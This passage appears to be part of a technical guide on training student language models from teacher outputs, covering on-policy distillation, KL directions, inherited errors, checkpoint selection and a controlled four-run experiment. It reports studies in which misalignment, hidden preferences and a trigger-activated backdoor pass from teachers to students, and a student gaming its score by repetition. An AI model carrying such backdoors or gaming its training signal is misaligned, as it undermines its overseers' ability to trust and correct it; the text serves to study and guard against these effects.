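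The method requires up to eight generated texts per question, plus the frozen copy's readings. The choice of rewriter still matters, since replacing Qwen3-14B with Gemma4-26B-A4B lowered the 2Wiki score to 62.4. The selection step can also err, because the frozen copy sees the question and the passages as well as the trace, and so can find the right answer even when the trace contains a faulty step. In the translation task, an editor could keep the student's predicate names and correct only the logic, but a faulty formula could still pass the prover.

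### Letting the teacher score the student's text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes all of the training answers, and the teacher only scores them token by token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If S is the student's probability for a possible next token and T is the teacher's, then, summed over all tokens,

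reverse KL = Σ S log(S / T)

forward KL = Σ T log(T / S)

Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a mistake that the student almost never makes has little influence on training. Li and colleagues calculate this for a single decision. Suppose the student makes an error with probability p and the teacher makes it with probability q. The push towards the error is proportional to

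p(1 − p) × [log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))] with reverse KL

q − p with forward KL

With p = 0.0007 and q = 0.2, the results are about 0.004 and 0.2, so the push is roughly fifty times weaker with reverse KL.

The experimental results match the direction of this prediction. Forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. Students trained with reverse KL also made far fewer of these errors than forward-KL students that performed equally well on the task, which is direct evidence that a training method can reduce an inherited error without losing accuracy.

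The protection can fail. When training ran for five times the original 42 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the error at the teacher's rate. Students that already made the error in as few as 0.1% to 0.3% of their outputs acquired it within the original 42 steps. So before choosing this method, a team should measure how often the student already makes each of the teacher's known errors.

Broad behaviour passes to the student more easily. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers on a narrow kind of task, such as medical advice, and trained students from the same starting model on harmless prompts. They used the same number of training steps for each method. The table shows how often a Llama-3.1-8B student gave misaligned answers, compared with 83.3% of the time for its teachers.

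| Training method | General prompts (%) | Mathematics prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Teacher's text with its full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

On general prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than ordinary fine-tuning. In a related test, removing the student's misaligned outputs before each update made no difference. Li and colleagues' explanation fits both sets of results. The formatting error they studied depends on one choice that the student rarely makes, while a general tendency can spread through choices it makes all the time.

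Other experiments also provide evidence against relying on this method as a safeguard. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a few hundred distinct texts, each reused several times, transferred a hidden preference about 90% as strongly as 20,000 texts did. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reports that on-policy training instilled a bias with substantially fewer examples than training on fixed teacher outputs. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that passed to students when the prompts contained its trigger. Limiting the size of the teacher's signal delayed the transfer in some tests but did not reliably prevent it.

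The student can improve even when its teacher cannot solve the training problems, so the teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to their training value. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared two teachers and found slightly larger gains from problems both got wrong than from problems both got right. The student can also raise its score by repeating itself, because repetition makes the next token easy to predict and brings teacher and student into agreement. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), this effect raised the share of repetitive outputs from 16.8% to 48% during training.

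Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, try to remove the effect of the teacher's stock phrases and templates from its scores. They compare teacher and student at each token, with and without the prompt. They leave a token out of training if the two models disagree strongly and removing the prompt hardly changes the disagreement, because the teacher's score then probably reflects its usual phrasing rather than the prompt. This raised average accuracy on visual understanding from 50.5 to 54.0, which is only indirect evidence that the student inherits fewer of the teacher's stock phrases and templates.

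On-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and the teacher has to run throughout training. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that stores the student's texts and the teacher's scores once, so the teacher doesn't have to keep running. But the student trains on any faulty scores again each time it reuses the data. Choosing a teacher is also difficult. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher was the least effective.

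### Passes, dataset size and stopping

Each extra pass over the data gives the student another chance to learn accidental patterns. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, longer training on a teacher's number lists could strengthen the hidden preference while making the student worse at ordinary text. A cautious team would start with one pass and regularly save copies of the model (checkpoints).

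More silver data also brings diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues varied the synthetic set from 5,000 to 100,000 examples and found that most of the improvement came early in that range. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, an Olmo student's helpfulness fell at the largest synthetic budget, about 98,000 examples. A team also can't rely on clean data to offset bad data, since a November 2026 study of small models found that adding clean data can strengthen the bad data's effect.

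Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent the student from inheriting the generator's hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that hidden traits transferred only with LoRA-style training, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer under full fine-tuning too.

The best time to stop training is when the score on human-written validation data stops rising. Validation data written by the teacher would reward imitation. The validation problems must stay out of both training and the final test, and all the problems about one passage should be on the same side of the split. With 200 problems and an accuracy of 35%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points is too small to justify choosing one checkpoint over another.

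When choosing a checkpoint, the scoring rule matters as much as the data. Li and colleagues compared checkpoints in 13 groups, each containing a healthy model and a failing one. Judging them only on the quality of outputs that could be parsed led to a failing model being chosen 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice. Scoring unusable outputs as zero never led to a failing model being chosen. For translation into logic, a formula that the prover can't read should count as wrong, because a student that writes only a few readable formulas may get most of those right.

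### The four runs

A team can test whether filtering or human data made the difference by training four students that differ only in those two factors. For example, each student could get 5,000 translation problems, with 4,500 from a source without human translations, such as ProofWriter, and 500 from FOLIO.

| Run | 4,500 generated translations | Translations of the 500 FOLIO problems |
|---|---|---|
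| 1 | Raw | The teacher's first attempts |
| 2 | Filtered | Attempts by the teacher that passed the filter |
| 3 | Raw | Human |
| 4 | Filtered | Human |

The raw set should have the same mix of labels, passage lengths and estimated difficulty as the filtered set. Otherwise run 2 would train on easier problems than run 1. All four runs use the same 500 FOLIO problems, chosen from those with at least one passing translation from the teacher. If human data replaced ProofWriter problems, a gain could come from FOLIO's richer English rather than the human formulas. *Beyond the Answer* recommends similar controls for comparing traces, including the same starting model, optimiser settings, number of updates and order of examples.

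Each student then takes two tests. One measures accuracy on human-written problems from a source that none of the runs used. The other measures how often the student repeats the teacher's known mistakes in sampled outputs. Suppose the students repeat 60%, 45%, 50% and 41% of those mistakes in runs 1 to 4:

effect of filtering = 45 − 60 = −15 points without human data, and 41 − 50 = −9 with it

effect of human data = 50 − 60 = −10 points without filtering, and 41 − 45 = −4 with it

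Both measures help, but human data adds less after filtering, so they must partly remove the same mistakes.

Telling such effects from chance takes several seeds. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs with five seeds each has a standard error of about 1.3 points. That would make the 4-point effect fairly secure, but not a 2-point effect. The team should also look at each seed separately. In Li and colleagues' longer runs, some students acquired the teacher's error completely and others not at all, so an average would make it look as if every student had acquired a little of it.

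| Outcome | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Run 2 is more accurate than run 1 and repeats fewer mistakes | The filter removes errors that the student would have learned |
| Run 2 is more accurate but repeats just as many mistakes | Filtering improves the data, but those mistakes pass the check |
| Runs 1 and 2 do equally well on both tests | Correctness matters little here, and the filter may not be worth the examples it discards |
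| Run 3 beats run 1, but run 4 only equals run 2 | Human data makes up for errors that the filter would have removed anyway |
| Run 4 beats run 2 | Human data corrects errors or habits that the filter misses |
| Run 4 does worse than run 2 | The human translations contain errors or conflict with the teacher's conventions |

If human data raises the student's score on FOLIO but not on the outside test, the student has probably learned FOLIO's conventions. If accuracy rises on both but the student repeats the generator's mistakes just as often, the human data has improved the student's performance without reducing what it inherits.

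To test the other measures, a team can use the same design but replace the human-data factor with a comparison of one teacher against several, or of the teacher's traces against rewritten drafts. Testing for a hidden trait also requires a control like the "placebo teacher" in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, which is the same base model fine-tuned on similar documents without the trait. Training a student on the placebo teacher's outputs shows how much of the change comes from the training procedure.
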